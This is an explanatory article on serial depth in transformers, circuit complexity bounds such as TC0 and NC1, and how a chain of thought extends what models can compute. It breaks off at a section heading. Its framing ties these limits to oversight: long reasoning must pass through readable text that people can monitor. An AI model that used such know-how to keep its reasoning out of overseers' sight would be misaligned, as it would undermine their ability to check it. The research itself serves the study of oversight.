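# Serial depth, inference-time computation and the oversight of fast reasoners

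## What are serial depth, parallel width and inference-time computation?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Almost all use the transformer, a design that does a huge amount of arithmetic in parallel but only a fixed number of sequential steps before producing each piece. When a problem needs more sequential steps, the model can write down an intermediate result, read it back as input and continue.

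Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in a computation where each step depends on the result of the previous one. Inference-time computation is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. Both matter for safety because people can read the intermediate text a model writes. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, starts from the observation that a long enough chain of reasoning in a transformer has to pass through that text. The length at which this happens depends on how a transformer works.

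### One token through a transformer

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose a model has to continue the text "seven times eight is". *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), describes the steps formally. In outline, they are as follows.

The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) learned during training, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Without the second vector, the first layer would receive the same input for a token wherever it appeared in the sentence.

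These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from the vector at each position. To update the word "is", the layer multiplies the query at "is" with the key at every position so far to get one score per position. It scales the scores, turns them into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. Positions further to the right get a weight of zero, so information flows only from earlier text to later text. A layer usually runs several attention "heads" at once and adds up their results.

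The second part is a small network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, sets negative entries to zero, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Both parts add their output to the vector they receive instead of replacing it.

After the top layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from these probabilities, a step called sampling, and appends it to the text. This completes one forward pass, which is one run of the input through all the layers and yields one next token. The next pass starts with the longer text. A model's chain of thought is the text it writes this way before giving its answer, and reads back as it goes.

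Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the keys and values at old positions stay the same when new tokens arrive. The software stores them in the KV cache (for "key" and "value"), so a new pass has to compute vectors only for the newest position.

### Why only the sampled token returns to the bottom

The cache carries the model's earlier computation forward, but each layer can use only part of it. Layer 40 at the newest position builds its attention from the output of layer 39, so it can use only what earlier positions had computed by the end of that layer. If a useful intermediate result first appeared at an earlier position in the output of layer 60, the newest position can use it only from layer 61 upwards. In a 100-layer model, that leaves 40 layers in which to build on it, and any further result will appear at a higher layer than the first.

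*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls such states "depth-frozen". They stay in the cache but can never return to the bottom of the stack to pass through all the layers again. The top layer's output does not enter the cache. Only the sampled token returns to the bottom, and with a vocabulary of 131,072 it conveys at most 17 bits, whereas the top-layer vector used to sample it holds thousands of numbers.

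This also means a long prompt adds no layers to the chain. Information climbs a layer every time it moves from one position to another, so a 100-layer model given a 10,000-word document still runs at most 100 layers in sequence before it outputs its first token.

This restriction allows the hardware to process all positions at once during training, going in sequence only through the layers, because the whole text already exists and no position waits for the top-layer output of an earlier one. Wang and colleagues note that the restriction has no benefit once the model is generating text, since generation goes token by token anyway. Some newer designs loosen it by feeding internal vectors back to the bottom layer or by looping the layers.

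### Depth, width and total work

Someone who adds eight numbers one after another has a chain of seven steps. Four people can instead add the numbers in pairs, then two people add the four results in pairs, and one person adds the last two numbers, which makes a chain of three steps. Both methods take seven additions, but they differ in serial depth, the length of the chain (seven or three), and in width, the number of operations that run at the same moment (one, or up to four). The pairwise method sums *n* numbers in about log₂ *n* steps.

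Even with one processor for every operation, a computation of depth *d* takes time proportional to *d*, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain. Extra processors help only with the width, so depth limits how fast the computation can run on any amount of hardware. A cleverer method can sometimes lower the depth, as the pairing did here, but it is not obvious that one always exists.

The same accounting applies to a language model. If a model with 100 layers writes 10,000 tokens, it can chain up to 1,000,000 layer steps, leaving the prompt aside, because each token needs 100 steps in sequence and the pass for one token cannot begin until the previous token exists. If the same model instead answers 10,000 separate questions with one token each, it still performs 1,000,000 layer steps, but no pass waits for any other, so the longest chain is 100. Running 100 independent attempts of 100 tokens each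 and then picking the best falls in between, with a longest chain of up to 10,000 steps before the selection.

| 10,000 tokens, 100 layers | Layer applications | Longest chain of layer steps | Passes that can run at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text of 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 | up to 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 100 separate texts of 100 tokens | 1,000,000 | up to 10,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 separate one-token answers | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

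The table follows Wang and colleagues, who give the serial depth of generation as proportional to the number of tokens times the number of layers. This is an upper limit. A model that pads its answer with filler doesn't use the long serial chain available to it. Each token also passes information to the next only through the few bits it carries, apart from what the upper layers can fetch from the cache.

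Counting each layer as one step is also a simplification. A layer contains multiplications and long sums, and a sum over a longer text takes more rounds of adding numbers in pairs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count elementary operations on at most two numbers. By that measure, the depth of a layer grows slowly, with the logarithm of the text's length and of the vector's size. Layer applications also differ in how much computation they take, since a late token has more earlier text to attend to than an early one. The layer count is still good enough for comparing one long text with many short ones.

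### How people measure the computation

Five terms recur in any discussion of how much computation a model uses.

- Parameters are the numbers inside a model, mostly the entries of its matrices, that training adjusts and that then stay fixed while people use the model.
- A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one elementary piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.
- Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into setting the parameters.
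- Inference compute is the number of FLOP that go into running the finished model, and it grows with every token that the model reads or writes.
- A reasoning effort setting is a control with which the user tells a model how much computation to put into an answer, usually by letting it write a longer chain of thought.

Some research papers already mention effort settings when they credit AI. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, on their new algorithm for a decades-old problem about networks. They say that the main ideas came entirely from AI, "specifically 6.2 Astra, on a mixture of Ultra and Max effort", meaning OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A reader can't tell from such a label how many tokens the model wrote, or whether it wrote them in one long chain or many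 short ones. A FLOP count doesn't distinguish one long chain from many short ones either, because it measures total work, and all three rows of the table above would have roughly the same count.

### Circuits and complexity classes

Theorists study what a given depth can and cannot achieve by replacing the neural network with a simpler model called a circuit. A circuit is a network of gates joined by wires, without loops. Each gate computes one bit (a zero or a one) from its input bits. A gate can be AND, OR, NOT, or majority, which gives 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, which corresponds to total work. Its serial depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

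A single circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study families of circuits, with one circuit for each input length *n* and a simple procedure that generates them all. They then ask how size and depth grow with *n*. "Polynomial" size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. "Constant" depth means that the depth stays the same however long the input gets. Constant-depth families are the natural match for a fixed-depth transformer, one whose number of layers does not grow with its input, because a longer text makes the computation wider but not deeper.

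A complexity class is a set of problems that one kind of machine can solve within given limits. Seven of them matter here.

- **AC0** holds the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may take any number of inputs.
- **TC0** is the same with majority gates added, which in effect lets the circuit count.
- **NC1** holds the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs and the depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of *n*.
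- **L** holds the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of *n*, enough to keep a few positions in the input in mind.
- **NL** allows the same small memory to a machine that may guess, and that succeeds if any run of guesses leads to a "yes".
- **NC** holds the problems that polynomially many processors can solve together in a time bounded by a fixed power of the logarithm of *n*.
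- **P** holds the problems that one ordinary processor can solve in polynomial time.

Each class contains the one before it:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ NC ⊆ P

Only the first inclusion in this row is known to be strict. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that majority, which is in TC0, is not in AC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that even TC0 and P have not been proved different. If they were the same class, constant depth would be enough for everything an ordinary computer can do in polynomial time. Very few theorists believe they are the same.

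Their survey's description "open" still holds, although AI systems have settled several famous problems in complexity theory since it appeared in August 2026. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), a November paper on how AI models read diagrams, lists a closely related chain of complexity classes from TC0 through logarithmic memory towards polynomial time, with "every inclusion conjectured strict and none proved". *Path Isolation and Reachability in Surface-Embedded Graphs* (2026), from the same month, calls L versus NL a big open question.

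The autumn's results on nearby classes have mostly been equalities, and none shows that two classes in the row are different. OpenAI proved that L = RL = BPL, which means that a machine with logarithmic memory can solve no more problems by tossing coins than it can without them. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) reports the version for the proof checker Lean. *NL = UL* (Hoza, 2026) showed that any problem a guessing machine with small memory can solve can also be solved by such a machine with at most one successful run of guesses. *LogCFL = UAuxPDA(O(log n), poly(n))* (Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) extended the technique to a class that lies between NL and NC.

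The main separation of the season was VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI proved on November 23. It concerns algebraic circuits, which add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits, and shows that no such circuits of polynomial size compute a polynomial called the permanent. VP and VNP are algebraic analogues of P and NP (NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check). But Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the theorem does not imply even the corresponding separation for circuits on bits, and that it gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. On December 3, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he still listed P versus NP as open and did not expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

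How much to trust the conjectures is a matter of judgment, and a result from this year is some reason for caution. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any algorithm for certain logic puzzles must be. Aaronson writes that this lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96%.

Individual problems can also be reclassified. In June, five researchers showed that bipartite matching, the task of pairing off two groups so that everyone gets an acceptable partner, is in NC. The question had been open since the 1980s, when the fast parallel methods all needed random bits, according to Aaronson (2026) in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* Proving that a machine stays within TC0 therefore does not show that any particular problem in P is beyond it. That conclusion also requires assuming that the problem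 lies outside TC0, which no one has proved for any problem in P.

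## What can a transformer not compute in a single forward pass?

In a single forward pass, a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in TC0, the class that constant-depth circuits with majority gates can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved this in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* for transformers with logarithmic precision, meaning that the number of bits in each internal value is proportional to log *n* for an input of *n* tokens. The bound holds for any setting of the parameters, so more training can't remove it. The bound no longer applies once the model reads its own output back, as in a chain of thought.

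Identifying a position in a text of length *n* takes log₂ *n* bits. A vector with logarithmic precision can therefore point to a few other positions, but it can't hold a lossless copy of the whole text.

### From transformer to circuit

The proof builds a circuit that reproduces the transformer's arithmetic layer by layer. A value of *c* log₂ *n* bits has only *n*ᶜ possible settings, so a circuit can compute any function of it with a look-up table of depth 3 and polynomial size. NOT gates negate the bits, one AND gate detects each possible input, and one OR gate per output bit combines the AND gates for the inputs that make that bit 1. For a text of 1,024 tokens, a table that takes two 10-bit values has about a million rows.

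The construction then goes as follows, where *s* stands for the depth of a circuit that adds up *n* numbers.

1. A table turns each token and its position into a starting vector (depth 3).
2. For all pairs of positions at once, a table computes the attention score (depth 3).
3. An adding circuit totals the scores at each position (depth *s*).
4. A table divides each score by the total and multiplies the result by the vector it weights (depth 3).
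5. An adding circuit sums the weighted vectors (depth *s*).
6. A table does the rest of the layer, including the MLP (depth 3).

Steps 2 to 6 have a combined depth of 9 + 2*s*, so a transformer with *d* layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2*s*)*d*. This depth does not depend on *n*, although a longer text needs larger tables and more of them in parallel. Only the additions need majority gates. A table can hold any function of its input, so the bound still applies with a more elaborate MLP or a different attention formula.

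Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that the limit comes from processing all positions at once, and they conjecture that any architecture as easy to run in parallel has similar limits.

### How the assumptions change the class

Real models store numbers in 16 or 32 bits however long the text is, so their precision is constant. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single pass with constant precision can solve only problems in AC0, the class without majority gates. Such a model can't count in a long enough text, because a running total stops growing once it is so large that adding 1 rounds back to the same number, and the weight of 1/*n* needed to average over a text of length *n* eventually rounds to zero.

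The timing of rounding matters too. Li and colleagues point out that the earlier TC0 proofs in effect add all the numbers exactly and round once at the end, whereas hardware rounds after every addition. They proved that the TC0 bound still holds for fixed-point numbers when every addition is rounded, but left open whether it holds for floating-point numbers, which have an exponent, at logarithmic precision.

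The kind of attention also makes a difference. Real models use softmax attention, which spreads its weight over many positions. Theorists often study hard attention, which looks only at the highest-scoring position, or, in the averaging version, at all positions that tie for the highest score. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the known bounds for encoders, which are transformers in which a position may also attend to later text:

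| Attention | Bits per value | A single pass solves only problems in |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, or averaging hard attention | proportional to log *n* | TC0 |
| Softmax, or averaging hard attention | constant | AC0 |
| Hard attention to one position | unlimited | AC0 |

Decoders, the transformers that generate text, can compute no more than encoders unless they write a chain of thought. The bounds in the two softmax rows are essentially tight. Transformers can solve every problem in TC0 at logarithmic precision, and every problem in AC0 at constant precision, if their vectors can get longer with the text and their parameters can differ between input lengths. Transformers with hard attention to one position cannot even solve everything in AC0.

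The last assumption is uniformity, the requirement that one simple procedure generates the circuits for all input lengths. Without it, a circuit family can solve problems that no algorithm can. Suppose the input is a string of *n* ones and the question is whether the *n*th computer program ever halts. Each *n* has one correct answer, which can be built into the circuit for that length. Several earlier bounds on transformers used such non-uniform classes, which made them hard to compare with classes like P. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a machine with logarithmic memory can write out their circuit for a transformer, because it needs only a few counters to keep track of where it is.

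### Composing permutations of five objects

A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them, and there are 120 of these. The task is to read a list of *n* permutations and work out where the objects end up after applying them in order. The yes-or-no version is to decide whether every object ends up where it began.

Swapping the first two objects in the row ABCDE gives BACDE, and then moving the first object to the end gives ACDEB. The same two instructions in the opposite order give BCDEA and then CBDEA. Because the order of the instructions affects the result, a model can't find the answer by counting how often each instruction occurs. Counting how often each number occurs is enough for addition modulo 7, which is in TC0.

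David Barrington proved in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is complete for NC1, meaning that the task is in NC1 and that constant-depth circuits can translate every other problem in NC1 into it. The translation uses permutations to do logic. To compute the AND of two bits, it represents a 1 in the first bit by a permutation *a*, a 1 in the second bit by a permutation *b*, and a 0 in either by leaving everything in place. It then applies the first bit's permutation, the second bit's, the reverse of the first, and the reverse of the second. If either bit is 0, the other moves cancel and the objects stay in their original order. If both bits are 1, the order changes, provided *a* and *b* are a suitable pair.

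One extra fixed permutation gives NOT, and AND and NOT together are enough to build any circuit. Each level of the circuit makes the list about four times longer, so a circuit of depth log₂ *n* becomes roughly *n*² permutations, which is still polynomial. The method needs five objects because, with four or fewer, combinations nested deeply enough always cancel out.

If a single pass could compose permutations at every length, TC0 would therefore contain all of NC1. Most theorists believe that it doesn't.

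The task still needs far fewer than *n* sequential steps. Composition is associative, so neighbouring permutations can be merged in any grouping as long as the list stays in order. The pairwise method for adding numbers therefore works here too, with each merge a look-up in a fixed 120 × 120 table. A tree of merges takes log₂ *n* rounds, so 1,024 permutations take ten rounds instead of the 1,023 steps needed to work through the list one by one. The number of rounds still grows with *n*, whereas the depth of a fixed-depth transformer does not.

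Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the permutation task from scratch. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five. In one version of the experiment, the model still failed when it received the correct partial result at every position as an extra training label, so lack of guidance in training doesn't explain the failure. With the same kind of help, shallow models did well on addition modulo 7 at moderate lengths. When the models wrote out the partial results and read them back, they could also solve the permutation task.

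Composing permutations is a hard case of state tracking, which means following a situation through a series of changes. The formal model is an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time and changes state according to a fixed rule. For permutations of five objects, the states are the 120 possible arrangements. The sets of strings that automata can recognise are called regular languages.

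### Finding a path through a graph

Graph connectivity is the question of whether a path leads from one point of a network to another. Many inference problems have this form, such as deciding whether A implies Z from a jumble of statements like "A implies B" and "B implies C".

Deciding whether one node in a graph can be reached from another is complete for L if the links run both ways and for NL if they are one-way. Both classes contain NC1, so the impossibility result for graphs needs a weaker assumption than the one for permutations. A fixed-depth transformer cannot solve the one-way version unless TC0 equals NL, which would be even more surprising than TC0 = NC1.

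This problem also has a fast parallel method. The first round finds every pair of points connected by a path of at most two links. Each later round joins these paths end to end, which doubles the maximum length, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 points. The computation is shallow, but it is extremely wide because each round tries every possible midpoint for every pair, which takes about *n*³ checks for *n* points.

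Merrill and Sabharwal also list harder problems, such as deciding whether a grammar generates a string when both are part of the input. This problem is P-complete, so a single pass can solve it at all input lengths only if TC0 = P.

### Which limits are proved outright

The results for logarithmic precision so far all depend on a separation that no one has proved, and a proof seems a long way off. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (October 2026) describes the current frontier as finding an explicit function that polynomial-size circuits of threshold gates can't compute at depth two, whereas TC0 allows any constant depth.

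The permanent, the polynomial in the VP ≠ VNP theorem, is a partial exception. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that it lies outside TC0 if the circuits follow a stricter uniformity rule than in Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 theorem. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity that the counterpart of VP ≠ VNP for ordinary circuits would be a lower bound against polynomial-size circuits of depth (log *n*)². Such circuits include all of TC0, so that bound would place the permanent outside TC0 under Merrill and Sabharwal's rule too, but no one has proved it.

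A conditional theorem establishes its conclusion only if its assumption is true. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists hardness results that researchers had derived from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, such as a lower bound on the time needed to find a clique, a group of points in a network all linked to one another. The derivations are still valid after the refutation, but they no longer show that these problems are hard. TC0 ≠ NC1 is a different conjecture and has not been refuted.

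Some limits don't depend on unproven conjectures about TC0. Majority, parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones) and the composition of five-object permutations are all provably outside AC0. A transformer with constant precision therefore can't compose these permutations for sequences of every length. The same is true of transformers with hard attention to one position, which Michael Hahn (2020) and Hao and colleagues (2022) studied. Merrill and Sabharwal cite both papers for the result that such transformers can't compute majority. The hard-attention result has little bearing on real models, which use soft attention.

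Other unconditional results rely on limits to how much information a layer can pass on. Suppose a prompt lists everyone's mother and then everyone's employer, and asks who employs Ana's mother. The model has to look up Ana's mother first, then her employer. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) shows that a single layer composing two functions in this way must sometimes give the wrong answer when the lists are larger than the layer's parameters.

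Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended this kind of result to decoders with any constant number of layers. Hahn had suggested that proving an unconditional bound for encoders would imply a breakthrough in circuit lower bounds. Chen, Peng and Wu avoided that obstacle by using a weakness of decoders. The computation at each position cannot use later text, and it can pass on only a limited number of bits.

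Their theorem covers a model with *L* layers and a chain of function compositions whose length grows with *L*. Let *n* be the length of the text in tokens, and let *W* be the number of attention heads times the length of a vector times the bits per number. The model fails to compute the chain whenever *W* is at most *n* raised to the power 1/16ᴸ. The theorem is important for theory but does not apply at practical sizes. With 32 heads, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 16 bits per number, *W* is 2²¹. Even for a single layer, the theorem would apply only to texts of at least 2³³⁶ (about 10¹⁰¹) tokens, and each further layer multiplies the exponent by 16.

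### What more layers buy

Permutation composition and graph connectivity both take about log₂ *n* parallel rounds, so a transformer whose depth grows at that rate should be able to solve them. Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky showed in 2024 that transformer layers correspond to rounds of communication between many machines working in parallel. So transformers can run algorithms written for such machines, including one that solves graph connectivity in a logarithmic number of rounds.

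Liu and colleagues had already built transformers of logarithmic depth for automata in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023), using the same idea of merging neighbours. A "shortcut" here is a way to reach the final state without going through the earlier states one by one. They found that ordinary training also produces shortcuts, but they were brittle. Their theoretical construction, however, needs a different set of parameters for each input length and leaves out the residual connections, through which each part of a layer adds its output to the vector it receives.

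*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) removed both restrictions with a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers several times. Such a model can recognize any regular language by running a block of eight layers log₂ *n* times and then nine final layers, with the same parameters at every length. If the layers can all differ, 4 log₂ *n* + 5 layers are enough, with the logarithm rounded up. A list of 1,024 permutations therefore takes 89 layer applications with looping, or 45 separate layers. Connectivity takes 2 log₂ *n* + 18 layers, which is 38 for 1,024 points.

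Extra width is a poor substitute for depth. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the length of the text, whether through longer vectors or blank padding tokens. If permutation composition lies outside TC0, a fixed-depth model would need width that grows faster than any polynomial to compute it.

They tested this by training transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations. Each permutation was one of the 60 ways to reorder five objects using an even number of swaps. One series of models had 6 to 24 layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Another had 6 layers and vectors of 128 to 1,024 numbers. For each size, they trained several models and recorded the last position at which the best one still reached 95% accuracy.

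Each doubling of the sequence length took about 4.8 more layers, while each doubling of the width let the model handle only about seven more permutations. According to the fitted lines, going from 6 to 24 layers raises the longest manageable sequence from about 23 permutations to about 310. Widening the six-layer model from 512 to 1,024 raises it only to about 30, although both changes roughly quadruple the number of parameters. The models were small and trained on a single task, and the width series has only four points, but the pattern matches the theory well.

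Unless NC = P, a transformer whose depth grows logarithmically with input length still can't solve any problem that is complete for P, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit.

### Growing inputs and fixed models

All the TC0 results concern inputs that grow without limit, whereas a real model has a fixed number of layers and a fixed context window. One could therefore argue that we can't infer anything from the theorems about what such a model can do. Merrill and Sabharwal concede in the 2022 paper that a transformer may easily solve the "impossible" problems when the input length *n* is small.

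For permutations the objection is largely right. With 32 layers, the 2025 construction handles any regular language on strings of up to 64 symbols, and with 80 layers it handles up to 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives lengths of 107 and 440,000, which ignore the rounding up to whole rounds.) For a million symbols it needs 85 layers. So the TC0 bound gives no reason to expect a model with 100 layers and a million-token context to fail on a list of permutations that fills the context.

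One construction guarantees these figures, but trained models can do better. At 24 layers, the construction reaches 16 symbols, while the models in the experiment reached about 310.

For graphs, context length is a tighter constraint than depth. The formula allows 128 points at 32 layers and about two billion at 80, but the construction needs *n*³ padding tokens to hold its midpoint checks, or about two million tokens for 128 points. A million-token context has room for at most 99 points. The construction also mixes attention heads that can use later text with heads that can't, which an ordinary decoder does not do. A construction that needs less padding may exist, but these numbers don't show that an 80-layer language model could trace paths through a huge network.

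Training also does not always find parameters that perform a given computation, even when such parameters exist. The models in these experiments saw only permutations, each already encoded as a single token. A language model must first extract the changes from ordinary prose, which takes up some of its layers, and its training does little to favor learning a tree of merges. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* notes that language models often got small composition problems wrong, at sizes far below those its theorem covers. The theorem therefore does not explain those failures, which probably result from what the models learned.

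A short prompt is therefore a poor test of the TC0 bound, whether the model succeeds or fails. Testing it on increasingly long inputs is more informative. If a model with fixed depth answers without intermediate text, its accuracy on permutation lists should break down beyond some length, and a deeper model's accuracy should break down at a greater length. Merrill and Sabharwal also suggest that if a transformer learns a problem on short inputs and then solves much harder instances perfectly, this would hint that the problem is in TC0.

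## How much power does a chain of thought add, and how long must it be?

A fixed-depth transformer can solve every problem in P with a chain of thought of polynomial length, but a chain of logarithmic length adds little or no power. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) establishes this by comparing the number of tokens a model writes with the time and memory an ordinary computer needs.

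| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length *n* | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| proportional to log *n* | only problems in L |
| proportional to *n* | every regular language, but nothing that takes an ordinary computer much more than *n*² steps |
| polynomial in *n* | exactly the problems in P |

### From a few tokens to a polynomial number

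The result in the logarithmic row follows from how much memory the simulation needs. A machine with logarithmic memory can simulate a single forward pass and has room to store log *n* tokens, so it can simulate the whole chain.

Li and colleagues showed that a model with a chain of only logarithmic length stays within TC0, at least if it uses fixed-point numbers. Only polynomially many chains of that length exist, so a circuit can contain one copy of the model for each. Each copy receives one chain and checks all its tokens at once, comparing each with the token the model would write at that point. Only the copy with the correct chain passes, and the circuit outputs its answer. With a vocabulary of two symbols and a text of *n* = 1,024 tokens, ten written tokens allow 1,024 chains. With a vocabulary of 131,072 they allow 2¹⁷⁰, which still counts as polynomial because it equals *n*¹⁷. Nobody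 could build a circuit that large, so the theorem does not imply that ten written tokens are useless to a real model.

A chain of linear length is enough for any automaton, because the model can write down the state after each symbol. For the list of 1,024 permutations from the previous section, it writes 1,024 arrangements. It gets each one from the previous arrangement and the next permutation with a single look-up, however long the list is.

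To show that a transformer with a chain of thought can solve every problem in P, Merrill and Sabharwal made it imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves a head along a tape and reads or writes one cell at a time. Each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote, and the direction in which the head moved. The model doesn't store the tape, so to read the current cell it adds up all the moves to get the head's position and then looks for the last token that wrote to that position.

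Attention computes averages, so a count of 6 appears as 6/20 at position 20 but as 6/50 at position 50, and this look-up can't match the two directly. The solution is to store each fraction with 1/20 or 1/50 respectively. The pairs (6/20, 1/20) and (6/50, 1/50) point in the same direction, so they become identical when layer normalisation, a routine step in transformers, rescales them to the same length.

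The chain can't take the model beyond P, because an ordinary computer can run a polynomial number of forward passes in polynomial time.

The constructions in the linear and polynomial rows rely on several assumptions:

- Each attention head averages over the positions that tie for the highest score.
- A position can attend to earlier positions but not to itself.
- Layer normalisation can apply to a selected part of a vector.
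- The number of bits per value grows with the logarithm of the text's length, including the chain.

The upper limits in the table also hold for models without the first three properties. The positive results show only that suitable parameters exist for each problem, not that any particular trained model has them.

### One gate per token

Li and colleagues proved that if a circuit with *T* gates can solve a problem, a constant-depth transformer can solve it by writing a chain of thought of *T* tokens, for any *T* polynomial in the input length. The transformer needs only constant precision, and the size of its vectors needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input length.

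A circuit that checks whether exactly one of two input bits is 1 shows how this works. It needs four gates, which are numbered 3 to 6 because the input bits are numbered 1 and 2. Gate 3 is the OR of bits 1 and 2, gate 4 is their AND, gate 5 is the NOT of gate 4, and gate 6, the output, is the AND of gates 3 and 5. The table traces the chain for the input "1 0".

| Last position so far | Instruction stored in its position vector | Values that attention fetches | Token written next |
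|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | OR of positions 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 (position 3) |
| 3 | AND of positions 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 0 (position 4) |
| 4 | NOT of position 4 | 0 | 1 (position 5) |
| 5 | AND of positions 3 and 5 | 1 and 1 | 1 (position 6) |

The vector that marks each position also encodes the type of the next gate and the positions of its inputs. Attention fetches the values at those positions, the MLP applies the gate, and the model writes the result as a token. That token enters the next pass at the bottom layer. The last gate therefore needs no more layers than the first, although it lies at depth three in the circuit. A circuit with a million gates in sequence would need a million tokens but the same small number of layers.

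The chain's length matches the circuit's size, not its depth. This is wasteful for wide, shallow circuits, because the model writes out gates one at a time even though they could run in parallel. Longer vectors reduce the waste. Li and colleagues proved that if the vectors can grow polynomially and precision is logarithmic, a model that writes *T* tokens has exactly the power of a circuit with *T* + 1 gates, each of which can compute any function in TC0.

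This construction builds the circuit into the model, so each input length needs a different model. The result is therefore non-uniform, and with polynomial chains it gives the class P/poly, which is larger than P and even contains the artificial halting problem from the previous section. Merrill and Sabharwal's Turing machine construction gives P because it uses one model for all input lengths.

At constant precision, a chain of thought provably adds power. A single pass stays within AC0, which cannot compute parity, but a chain of linear length can compute it. At logarithmic precision, the comparison with TC0 depends on conjectures, but *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* proves an advantage without them. For any number *L*, a one-layer transformer with a chain can compose *L* functions in sequence using a number of parameters that grows only with a power of log *n*, while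 an *L*-layer decoder without a chain needs a number of parameters that grows polynomially with *n*.

### Training with and without the chain

Li and colleagues tested the theory on four tasks: adding numbers modulo 7 or 2, composing permutations of five objects, iterated squaring, and computing the output of a circuit given in the prompt. They trained transformers of various depths, with vectors of 512 numbers, from scratch for up to a million steps on freshly generated examples.

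Each task had three versions. In the first, the model was trained on only the problem and the final answer. In the second, it also received the intermediate results as training labels but could not read them back. In the third, it learned to write the intermediate results as a chain of thought. The second version separates two possible benefits of a chain: more information during training and more sequential steps when the model runs.

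Iterated squaring starts with a number *r* and a modulus *p*. Each step squares the current number and keeps the remainder after division by *p*, so *n* steps give *r* raised to the power 2ⁿ, modulo *p*. With *r* = 3 and *p* = 101, the first five steps give 9, 81, 97, 16 and 54. Cryptographers conjecture that for suitable large moduli no parallel method is much faster than doing the squarings one by one.

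As the previous section showed, models without a chain did no better than guessing on permutations. Iterated squaring was also hard to learn without a chain, but a one-layer model with a chain could do it perfectly. On the three tasks other than addition, models always did better with the chain than with the extra labels, and the difference was largest for shallow models. Shallow models could often manage addition with the extra labels alone, but even there the chain helped with long inputs.

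The squaring result is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. Li and colleagues used prime moduli below 1,000, and acknowledge that these don't meet the conditions of the cryptographic conjecture. With numbers that small, the sequence of squares soon starts repeating, so in principle a model could count the squarings and look up the answer without a long chain of steps. The models without a chain of thought failed to learn this shortcut, but that doesn't show that a single forward pass can't compute it.

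The theorems so far treat a model as failing if it gets even one input wrong. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can reach. For long lists drawn from the 60 permutations of five objects that use an even number of swaps, the paper puts the ceiling at chance, one in 60. This result must assume that TC0 and NC1 differ, since otherwise a constant-depth circuit could solve the task completely.

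They then proved that a model can no longer solve problems above the ceiling if someone replaces its finished chain with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as dots or a repetition of the question. Producing the replacement and reading it take a fixed number of passes, and a fixed number of constant-depth computations is still a constant-depth computation. The result holds however the model was trained. In their experiments, small four-layer transformers composed lists of 8 to 128 elements perfectly with a chain and fell to chance accuracy when the chain was erased.

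He and colleagues ran the same test on open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Erasing the chain lowered accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing it, but shuffling its sentences did not lower accuracy. The drop shows that these models relied on what they had written, but a different model might be able to answer some of the problems in one pass, and nobody knows how many.

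### How short can the chain be?

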